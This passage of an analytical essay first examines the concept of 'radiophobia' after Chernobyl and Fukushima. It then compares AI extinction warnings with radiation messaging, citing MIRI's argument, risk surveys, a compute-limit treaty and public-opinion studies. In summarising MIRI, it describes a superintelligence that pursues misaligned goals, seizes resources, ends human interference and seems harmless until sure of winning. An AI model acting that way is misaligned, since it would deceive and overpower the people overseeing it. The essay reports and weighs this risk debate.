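Yalow was less convincing about dose limits. She opposed lowering the limit for workers partly because doing so would suggest that the existing one was harmful. By that reasoning, no regulator could tighten a limit in response to new evidence. She also cited 6,500 army X-ray technicians who had no more cancer than their colleagues after 29 years. But most of these men were only about fifty by then, and most cancers develop later in life.

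Lindberg's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on a threshold. He asks scientists on both sides of the argument over the linear model to agree that the risk from a small dose is small. At the official estimate of risk per unit of dose, a year of background radiation adds about 0.015 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, while cancer already causes 28% of deaths in the UK. He then looked at how nine large news outlets covered a Greenpeace report on the treated water at Fukushima. Many ran headlines suggesting that the water could damage DNA, and most neither explained how small the doses would be nor quoted a radiation expert. If experts stay silent, readers may well assume that the experts agree with the headline.

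Lindberg doesn't always follow his own advice. He repeats the implausible estimate of up to 200,000 abortions after Chernobyl. Readers should also know that *Viewpoint*, an article on a nuclear industry news site, gives his affiliation as the World Nuclear Association, a trade body.

More basically, his definition covers a mismatch in either direction, so a smoker who ignores high radon levels at home would count as radiophobic. It also relies on "actual" health effects, which specialists dispute at low doses. *Radiophobia* (Lindberg and Archer, 2022) cites research in which physicists, engineers and chemists rated nuclear risks lower than biologists did. Whether someone's fear exceeds the risk may therefore depend on which expert estimates the risk, unless the person is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

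Bobby Scott makes a bolder claim in *Radiophobia Harm, Its Main Cause, and a Proposed Solution* (2025), where he calls the linear model "invalid" and the main basis for radiophobia. Stover's patients in Denver were afraid of X-rays decades before regulators adopted the model, so the model can't be the only cause. Showing that it is the main one would take evidence about what frightened people believe.

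### How the word silences people

In January 1988 Adolph Kharash, of Moscow State University, visited people from Pripyat who had resettled in Kyiv. He recalls in *A Voice from Dead Pripyat* that they asked their visitors not to promote the "terrible word" radiophobia. He objected that the word makes physical illness, and the natural impulse to protect oneself and one's children, look like delusions.

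One of the people he met was the poet Liubov Sirota. In her poem "Radiophobia", from *Chernobyl Poems*, she asks whether the word means only a fear of radiation or perhaps a dread of betrayal, cowardice and lawlessness. She answers that it is what happens when survivors "refuse to submit to the truth meted out by government ministers". The Journal of the American Medical Association printed the poem in August 1992. Sirota is complaining about dishonesty, so a table of doses would not answer her, especially if it came from the same ministers.

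Other words ending in "-phobia" are also used as accusations. Buts (2020), in *Phobia*, studied how political writers use terms such as "Islamophobia" and "transphobia", which mix medical and political vocabulary. Those terms are usually used to accuse people of mistreating others, whereas "radiophobia" is often used against people who believe that somebody has harmed them. Steve Kidd (2014), writing in a nuclear trade magazine, urged the industry to insist that outside extreme cases fear of radiation is "nothing more than fear of fear itself". Anyone who accepts this view has no reason to ask what a frightened person was exposed to.

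Money and medical care can depend on how an illness is diagnosed. For *Life Exposed* (2002), the anthropologist Adriana Petryna studied Ukrainians seeking compensation. A medical panel had to link an illness to Chernobyl before the patient could receive certain benefits. She describes how Soviet doctors had earlier diagnosed many exposed workers with "vegetovascular dystonia", a vague disorder of the nerves and circulation, when their symptoms fell short of acute radiation sickness. Workers with that diagnosis found it much harder to show that radiation had made them ill.

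The system later erred in the other direction, attributing too much disability to the accident. According to the Chernobyl Forum, the number of Ukrainians officially disabled by the accident rose from about 200 in 1991 to more than 91,000 in 2001. Radiation is very unlikely to have caused this increase, and fear is unlikely to have caused it either. The economy had collapsed, and people had a financial reason to seek certification because it brought a pension.

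In *The Politics of Invisibility* (2014), a study of Belarus, Olga Kuchinskaya argues that people can know about radiation only through instruments, maps and health statistics. A government that cuts back monitoring and research therefore makes any harm harder to see. A lack of evidence of harm is not reassuring when the government has stopped collecting it, but it doesn't show that hidden harm exists either.

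In Japan, critics insulted the mothers Aya Hirata Kimura writes about as "radiation brain moms", a pun made by writing the Japanese word for radioactivity with the character for "brain". Some of these mothers took food to citizens' laboratories and compared the results with the official limits, whereas people with a phobia typically avoid what they fear.

### Kate Brown and her critics

The historian Kate Brown argues in *Manual for Survival* (2019) that Soviet officials and international agencies hid or overlooked widespread illness after Chernobyl. She found Soviet health records that described rising sickness in contaminated districts, and suggests that between 35,000 and 150,000 people died in Ukraine alone. The lower figure comes from the number of people receiving compensation for a spouse's death, and the higher one from an unnamed Ukrainian scientist.

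Jim Smith, an environmental scientist at the University of Portsmouth who has studied Chernobyl for decades, criticised Brown's book in the Journal of Radiological Protection in 2020 for neglecting most of the scientific literature and paying too little attention to the size of the doses. The doses do matter, since Ilyin and Pavlovskij's average of 1.2 mSv implies about 17,000 eventual cancer deaths across the whole Soviet Union at the official risk per unit of dose, half of Brown's lower figure for Ukraine alone. Brown could reply that the Soviet doses are not trustworthy, and the secrecy she documents is a fair reason to check them. But records of more illness in a district can't establish the cause without individual doses and a similar district for comparison. Doctors were also looking harder for disease after 1986, and compensation panels certified deaths under the rules that Petryna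 describes.

Nuclear Engineering International's *The lingering ghost of Chernobyl* complains that Brown and the makers of HBO's drama about the accident strengthen a "radiophobic narrative". That is a prediction about how audiences will feel. Smith's questions about dose are much more useful, because the answers could prove either him or Brown wrong.

### Milk, a missing record and a refused scan

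It would be unfair to call a mother in Fukushima city radiophobic for refusing to buy local milk in April 2011, even if every carton in her local shop was clean. In March, inspectors had found radioactive iodine in milk from the nearby town of Kawamata at up to 1,510 becquerels per kilogram, five times the limit. A one-year-old who drank half a litre of such milk a day until the iodine decayed would have received about 30 mGy to the thyroid. The government had banned milk shipments from the prefecture and began lifting the ban in stages on 8 April, but the mother had no easy way to check the new tests, and officials were still holding back most of their fallout forecasts. Milk from elsewhere cost little more, and because the iodine halved every eight days, she could avoid nearly all of it by switching for a couple of months.

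By 2016 the iodine was long gone. Japan limited caesium in milk to 50 becquerels per kilogram, and a child who drank a 200-gram glass at that limit every day for a year would receive about 0.05 mSv, slightly more than on a coast-to-coast US flight. Real milk contained much less. If the mother believes the milk will give her child cancer, she is enormously overestimating the risk. TEPCO admitted that year to its cover-up over the word "meltdown", but it didn't test the milk. Even so, avoiding the milk does her family no harm and may just be habit. Any cost falls on dairy farmers. She has no obligation to buy from them, but it would be wrong to tell other parents that the milk is poisonous.

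Suppose a villager from the Chernobyl region asks to see their dose card in 1987 and officials refuse. Ilyin and Pavlovskij describe these cards, which local health authorities filled in for each person under observation and sent to the republic's health ministry and to Moscow. Residents of the most contaminated provinces had received 10 to 15 mSv on average, but people from a few villages near the reactor had received 300 to 400 mSv from external radiation alone. By the official estimate of risk per unit of dose, the villager's added risk of fatal cancer could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. Even someone who believes that doses below 100 mSv are harmless couldn't tell the villager not to worry, because the villager's dose might be higher than that.

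Ilyin and Pavlovskij also mention villagers who feared radiation too little. Between 0.5% and 1% of the people examined had received more than 50 mSv from radioactive material inside their bodies, because they ignored the bans on eating food from their own farms. Most were pensioners, but some young farm workers also openly disregarded the instructions. A campaign against "radiophobia" would have harmed the health of everyone in this group.

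The word fits much better when a patient refuses a needed scan. Suppose a doctor thinks a man with a head injury has a 5% chance of a dangerous bleed, and that finding it early would save one in five patients who have one. The scan then has a 1 in 100 chance of saving his life, while its radiation has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing him years later. If he understands both numbers and still refuses because of the radiation, his fear is out of proportion, since the scan is about a hundred times more likely to save him than to kill him. Other patients refuse because of the cost, or because they could have an ultrasound or MRI scan instead, without ionising radiation.

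Doctors can also be too cautious about radiation. A radiologist complains in Applied Radiology's *About dose fears* that colleagues now use so little radiation for some head scans that the images are nearly useless. This is one doctor's opinion, but a patient scanned this way is exposed to radiation and may still not get a diagnosis.

### When fear is out of proportion

Anyone who calls a fear disproportionate should first know the dose, or at least an upper limit that the frightened person has reason to believe. The fear should be judged by what that person could have known at the time. If a reconstruction published years later shows that a family received 0.2 mSv, that doesn't make their decision to leave phobic.

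The information must also have been honest, including about uncertainty. An official who announces that 50 mSv is perfectly safe has misinformed people even if they received only 1 mSv, and once they find out, they may reasonably doubt the 1 mSv figure too. After a deception, it helps if someone independent can check the measurements.

Finally, the critic has to consider how much harm the caution does, and to whom. Switching brands of milk does a family almost no harm, so it can be reasonable even for a very small risk. Refusing a head scan or moving a bedridden grandmother can be fatal. Caution can also harm people who had no say in it, such as the farmer or the boy whose mother won't hug him.

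A fear that meets all three conditions is only a mistake about a risk. It doesn't mean the person is ill or settle what anyone owes them. An evacuee who wildly overestimates her chance of cancer has still lost her house. Lindberg and Archer come close to this position. They think that the history of dismissing people with the word "should render the term obsolete", and they call public discomfort with radiation from nuclear plants rational. Yet they want to keep the concept to explain why experts and the public disagree. A doctor needs neither the word nor the concept to tell the man with the head injury that the scan is about a hundred times more likely to save him than to kill him.

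## "No safe level" and worst-case claims about AI compared with the radiation message

Doctors can tell patients roughly how dangerous a head scan is because researchers have spent decades following people who received much larger doses of radiation. There is no comparable evidence about the danger that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, since that has never happened and would leave no one to study it. Some commentators still think warnings about this danger are repeating the history of the radiation message.

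### What the warnings claim

The best-known AI warning is a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the pioneering researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying the statement was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

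In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a more specific demand. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The campaign welcomes controllable AI tools for fields such as health and energy. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, says the proposal only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense.

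The starkest claim comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. They add that they are "not exaggerating for effect" and that people can still prevent this outcome.

Both writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sets out the reasoning in MIRI's *The Problem*. It has four main steps:

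1. AI progress won't stop at human level, so companies trying to match human abilities will soon produce something far beyond them.
2. Such a system will pursue long-term goals, because solving hard problems over long periods requires it.
3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, and have no reliable way to put a particular goal into them.
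4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no human interference, and a superintelligence would be able to take the first and end the second.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. To reach 90%, each of the four steps has to be about 97% likely, given the ones before it ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$). If each step is 80% likely, the total is about 41%, and if each is 50% likely, it is about 6%. This calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, but it helps explain how people who follow the same argument can reach very different conclusions.

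*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

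These figures often measure different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, but people might survive such a catastrophe. Hinton has suggested 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50% with no time limit.

Language models give much more uniform answers to the survey question. Kauk put it to 241 models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, their agreement gives users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

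### Does anyone say "no safe level"?

Hardly anyone says that there is no safe level of AI capability, and none of these three warnings does. MIRI staff have even drafted a treaty that leaves small AI projects alone. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban new training runs that take more than $10^{24}$ calculations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and let anyone do smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, including some that took more than $10^{24}$ calculations to train.

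*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, in Nautilus, comes closest to a zero-risk standard. It argues that with such high stakes it is "not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" that people can control the technology. No engineer could literally meet that standard, but it applies to superintelligence, not to simpler AI such as spam filters.

The extinction warnings describe a threshold, whereas under the linear no-threshold model (LNT) every millisievert adds the same small risk. MIRI argues that an AI system far beyond human ability would almost certainly overpower humanity, but that a system below some level of ability has no chance of doing so. On that argument, asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't add even a small risk of extinction.

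Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a developer is sure that one of the next four tenfold increases in training will cross it, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. The first increase then has a 1 in 4 chance of crossing the threshold. If nothing goes wrong, the second has a 1 in 3 chance and the third 1 in 2. The developer can't consider any further step safe, even though most of them would turn out to be harmless.

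Scher and colleagues therefore set their limits low, much as Ernest Pollard thought it safer to assume that radiation had no threshold.

The public may still hear something like "no safe level". The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out the conditions in the text, and someone who sees only the cover could conclude that all AI is deadly. People similarly misread "nobody has shown a threshold" as "every exposure is dangerous".

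### The argument from radiation to AI

Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* makes the comparison in its headline. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* goes further, blaming "nuclear Doomers" for the 1974 law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, in its view, amounted to a ban on nuclear energy for fifty years. That is poor history, because dozens of American reactors started up after 1974. But there is a serious argument behind the rhetoric:

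1. The no-safe-dose message led people to overrate small risks.
2. Overrating those risks caused harm.
3. Warnings about AI resemble the message.
4. So warnings about AI may cause similar harm.

The first two premises are partly true. The "no safe dose" message helps explain why Japan spent trillions of yen trying to get radiation doses down to 1 mSv a year. It doesn't explain why people dread reactors but not X-rays, or why the government evacuated the area around Fukushima Daiichi during the explosions there.

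The first premise also depends on knowing roughly how large the risk is, because a critic can't otherwise show that people overrate it. People know this for radiation but not for AI. Researchers disagree about the effect of 1 mSv, but their estimates of the added risk of fatal cancer run only from zero to perhaps 1 in 10,000, a gap of 0.01 percentage points. The AI researchers' answers span 70 percentage points. Anyone who uses the radiation story to prove that people are too afraid of AI has already assumed that the risk is small.

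Jim Prosser draws a different lesson from nuclear power in an essay quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026): "The communications failures didn't kill nuclear power. The disasters did." Prosser argues that the industry had talked over the public for two decades, so it had no trust to fall back on after the accidents. He thinks AI companies are making the same mistake by answering worries about jobs, homework and privacy with talk of civilisation. On this view, the lesson is for the people selling the technology. This fits the record of secrecy and false reassurance at least as well as the four-step argument does.

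### How the warnings resemble the radiation message

Most people can't check the dangers of radiation or AI for themselves, so they have to rely on experts, who disagree. Nobody can see a gamma ray, and a user can't tell from a polite reply what a model would do if it had more power. Often its developers can't either. MIRI quotes Hinton saying that once a network becomes complicated, researchers don't know what is going on inside it any more than they know what is going on in a person's brain.

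Science may not be able to settle either dispute. Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* calls LNT "trans-scientific", the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg's 1972 term for questions that can be asked of science but that science can't answer. His main example was low-dose radiation, where an experiment would need impossibly many mice. A decisive test of the worst-case claims about superintelligence might kill the people running it.

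Neither message leaves a middle ground, either. A parent who hears that any dose carries some risk has no level at which to stop worrying, and "everyone dies" doesn't allow for a partial disaster. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They prefer to compare it to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways, and they see disinformation and polarisation as early examples of such damage.

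Extinction by AI also has nearly every feature that makes up dread. It would be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, as well as new and poorly understood. People choose to use everyday AI, however, and usually benefit from it, as they do with a dental X-ray. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the psychometric method to AI, notes that people consistently see useful technologies as safer. Someone could therefore dread superintelligence and still feel relaxed about using a chatbot.

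### How they differ

LNT is based on cancers observed in people. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that regulators extrapolate from the harm of enormous doses to doses less than a hundredth or a thousandth as large. That is a large gap, but researchers did measure the harm at high doses, and INWORKS has since found more cancer among workers who received less than 100 mGy. No AI system has ever wiped out a species, so warnings of extinction have no measured harm to extrapolate from and rest on reasoning about what such a system would do.

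In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and cause human extinction. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and so could not sustain itself. They knew the relevant physics well enough to rely on the answer. Nobody has comparable equations for the goals of a superintelligence, so confidence that it would be safe is as hard to justify as confidence that it would be catastrophic.

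The two kinds of risk also distribute deaths differently, even when the expected number is the same. If each person in a country of ten million receives 0.1 mSv, LNT predicts about 50 deaths. Some families lose someone, but the country survives. A 1 in 200,000 chance of killing all ten million at once also gives 50 expected deaths, but almost certainly nobody dies, and if the event does happen, it kills the whole population.

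If regulators are wrong about low doses, they waste money or allow some additional cancers, but they can change the limit later. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, a point MIRI relies on heavily. Engineers normally make technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it, but MIRI argues that with superintelligence they would have to succeed on the first critical try.

But an unnecessary ban could be very costly too, much as closing reactors was. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Suppose that a long delay to medical research cost ten million lives. Counting only people now alive, about eight billion, it would still save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

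$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{800}$$

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If the stakes are high enough, a tiny invented probability can justify almost anything. This is a strong objection to acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, but a much weaker one against 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey. Still, a survey of opinions can't establish that the true figure is anywhere near 5%.

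Richards and colleagues also think extinction is extremely unlikely because AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations. Before it could do without them, companies would have to automate whole industries, and each stage would give people a chance to notice the danger and step in. MIRI doesn't expect such warning, because a superintelligence would have every reason to seem harmless until it was sure of winning. Much of the dispute is about whether clear warning signs would appear while people could still act on them. Richards and colleagues' argument weakens as robots take over more of the work.

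The two messages also differ in what a frightened person can do in response. Someone afraid of radiation can refuse a scan, move away or end a pregnancy, and much of the harm after Chernobyl and Fukushima came from such decisions or from similar ones made by officials. Individuals can't protect themselves from superintelligence in this way, even by giving up chatbots, so harm from AI warnings is more likely to come through despair or bad policy.

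Career choices may be an exception. In *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng reports that some high-school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. They were taking courses from a company that Ng's investment firm backs. His report is an anecdote, and the students' reluctance was reasonable if the warnings are right.

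### When the manufacturer gives the warning

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, told Americans that fallout was harmless, and outside scientists contradicted it. Some of the loudest warnings about AI, by contrast, come from the people building it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down the risk of catastrophe.

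Kayser-Bril suspects that the talk of extinction was strategic. In 2023, when European politicians were negotiating a law on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, it made those problems look small and implied that only AI companies could handle their own creations. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a similar complaint about executives who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

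The suspicion is reasonable, because a company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing, and he thinks the executives more likely noticed a useful story than planned one. Self-interest also can't explain the whole movement. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and MIRI wants to shut down the work that makes these companies valuable. Ng has interests too, since his firm invests in AI. As with the geneticists who hoped alarm about radiation would bring them funding, a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false.

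AI companies would also benefit if the public decided that its fear of nuclear reactors was a mistake. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, report that the companies hope to draw between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028.

After Three Mile Island, people who distrusted the company had a reason to be more afraid, whereas people who distrust an AI company may dismiss its warnings as advertising and end up less afraid than the evidence justifies. Amodei's position shows how hard such warnings are to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) describes a 38-page essay in which he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but also criticises the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as exaggerated, while his company continues to build the technology.

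### Bombs, reactors and other comparisons

Both sides choose the nuclear comparison that suits them. The signatories of the 2023 statement mention nuclear war, which almost everyone agrees is worth fearing, while their opponents talk about reactors, which have killed far fewer people than the public expected. Neither comparison shows whether the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war or that of reactors.

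Some writers would rather drop the nuclear comparison. In a written statement for US senators, Ng called it "highly questionable", arguing that AI helps people make better decisions while nuclear weapons blow up cities. His description fits today's products fairly well but doesn't answer an argument about future systems. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the parallel is distorting the debate about regulation.

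Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain in more detail why nuclear controls would be hard to copy. They accept an important similarity, which is that advanced AI needs specialised chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments can monitor the supply. But a nuclear power station can run without making bomb material, whereas the same AI model might help one person design a medicine and another design a nerve agent. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Companies also built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would instead borrow from agreements that limit behaviour, such as the US-Soviet agreement to keep the two countries' warships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other.

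These are good reasons to doubt that an atomic energy agency for AI would work. But they concern how easily governments can track the technology, which has little bearing on whether frightening people about AI will do harm. That depends on how people respond to warnings.

### Should a true warning be softer?

People who believe that AI will probably kill everyone can reply to advice about tone that, if they are right, a gentler message could lead governments to act too late, which would be far worse than upsetting people. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. Critics of LNT would answer that the nuclear industry is a bad model because its precautions are excessive. But someone could think it foolish to spend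 a fortune avoiding a tenth of a millisievert and still find a one in ten chance of human extinction unacceptable.

The history of radiation messaging gives some support to people who refuse to soften their warnings about AI. Lewis Strauss and Shunichi Yamashita both wanted to prevent alarm, and their overconfident reassurances gave the public a reason to doubt later ones. A researcher who privately puts the risk from AI at 50% but tells a reporter that it is "worth keeping an eye on" makes the same kind of mistake.

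That is a reason to say what one believes, how sure one is, and what the belief depends on. It doesn't excuse dropping the conditions to make a better headline. When Edward Lewis gave Congress his estimate of leukaemia deaths from fallout, he was open about how little data he had on small doses. An AI researcher can't offer a calculation like his, but can at least state whether a figure refers to extinction or to a lesser catastrophe, what period it covers, and which steps of the argument it rests on.

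## What AI warnings have done to public fear, trust and policy

Researchers can't observe how people would have felt since 2023 without the extinction warnings, but they can show different messages to different people and compare the results. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used news headlines to test the common complaint that talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

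The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms, and others about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried much more about problems like bias and job losses than about the survival of humanity.

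This is the best evidence that warnings about AI raise fear, because the researchers controlled who read what. But seeing a few headlines in a survey is very different from hearing warnings for three years, and a brief rise in concern may harm nobody. The experiments also don't address part of the complaint. Kayser-Bril suspected that extinction talk changed what European politicians spent their time on. That could happen even if people can easily worry about two things at once, because a parliament has to choose which law to debate first.

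### Which warnings people find compelling

A warning can raise concern without getting anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times on average ($15 \times 4 / 18 \approx 3.3$), usually alongside different messages.

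Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and extinction came last overall. The paper's abstract calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe extinction is a real danger and are looking for a better way to make the public demand regulation. Their method suits that purpose, but it only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still frighten people. The results also depend on how each message is worded. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered its whole theme's result. Only three messages were about extinction, and different ones might have done better.

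They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The survey didn't test these explanations, but the last one fits the history of fallout. Campaigners in the 1950s could talk about strontium in milk and children's teeth, but people warning about superintelligence have no comparable example.

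Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement warning of human extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searching for a term isn't the same as supporting a law, but reports of a few deaths that parents could easily imagine seem to have drawn more attention than a warning that everyone could die.

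### An evening at Harvard

People who choose to hear the whole argument may respond more strongly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 50 minutes on objections and questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose responses they could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

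The medians make the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so a few people moving to the next range could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, or been the least able to spot a weak argument. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and ten experts are too few to conclude much from.

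Kestin and Soares acknowledge other problems. The matched sample includes only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room, all of whom had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it.

A higher estimate isn't the same as greater fear, either. Nobody measured the Harvard audience's distress, as researchers did with Fukushima evacuees, so an attendee whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may have felt no more afraid than before.

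### Perceived risk and perceived benefit

Most people know AI mainly as a product and judge it partly by its usefulness. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the psychometric method to measure both perceived risk and usefulness. They gave each of 1,100 Germans, chosen to resemble the population, 15 statements from a list of 71 about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

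*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares their answers with those of 119 academic AI researchers. This second sample is much weaker, because the team recruited through its own contacts and by emailing people who had published on AI. Most of those who replied worked in Germany. The ratings in the first three rows run from −100 to +100:

| Measure | Public | AI researchers |
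|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average overall view | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Weight of benefit in a person's overall view | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Weight of risk in a person's overall view | −0.36 | −0.20 |

The weights come from a regression that predicts each person's overall view from their ratings of risk and benefit. Perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk for the public, and about three times as much for the researchers. If that is right, a company that wants people to like AI would do better to make it useful than to argue about how dangerous it is.

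However, the wording of the questions favoured benefit, because asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive. The public's answers to the two questions were very strongly correlated (0.87). A general liking or dislike of AI could also have produced all three ratings through the affect heuristic.

The public rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest development, followed by AI supervising people's private lives and AI determining warfare. "AI will destroy humanity" ranked below these three, although the public thought it more likely than the researchers did.

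Neither study shows how dread of AI compares with dread of nuclear power, because participants rated only AI, and not on the scales that make up dread. To compare them, the same people would have to rate AI, reactors and X-rays on those scales. They would need to rate chatbots and superintelligence separately, because a single rating for "AI" would average their views of an everyday tool with their views of a possible catastrophe.

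### Why trust in AI is low

In early 2026 an NBC News poll of 1,000 American voters found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

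The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports a survey of a national sample of American adults about scientists' credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they saw them as less prudent and thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Unlike attitudes to climate science, these views did not divide sharply by party.

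People have an obvious reason to doubt a company's prudence if they hear its executive say that AI might destroy humanity and then see the company keep building it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, complaining that chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". But its examples are mostly about jobs and social disruption. Dario Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out huge numbers of white-collar jobs, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had said it would weaken the economic power of highly educated voters.

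There is less reason to blame extinction warnings for public distrust of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, in various polls, the share of people worried about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% despite the publicity since 2023. If the warnings were driving distrust, that share should have risen.

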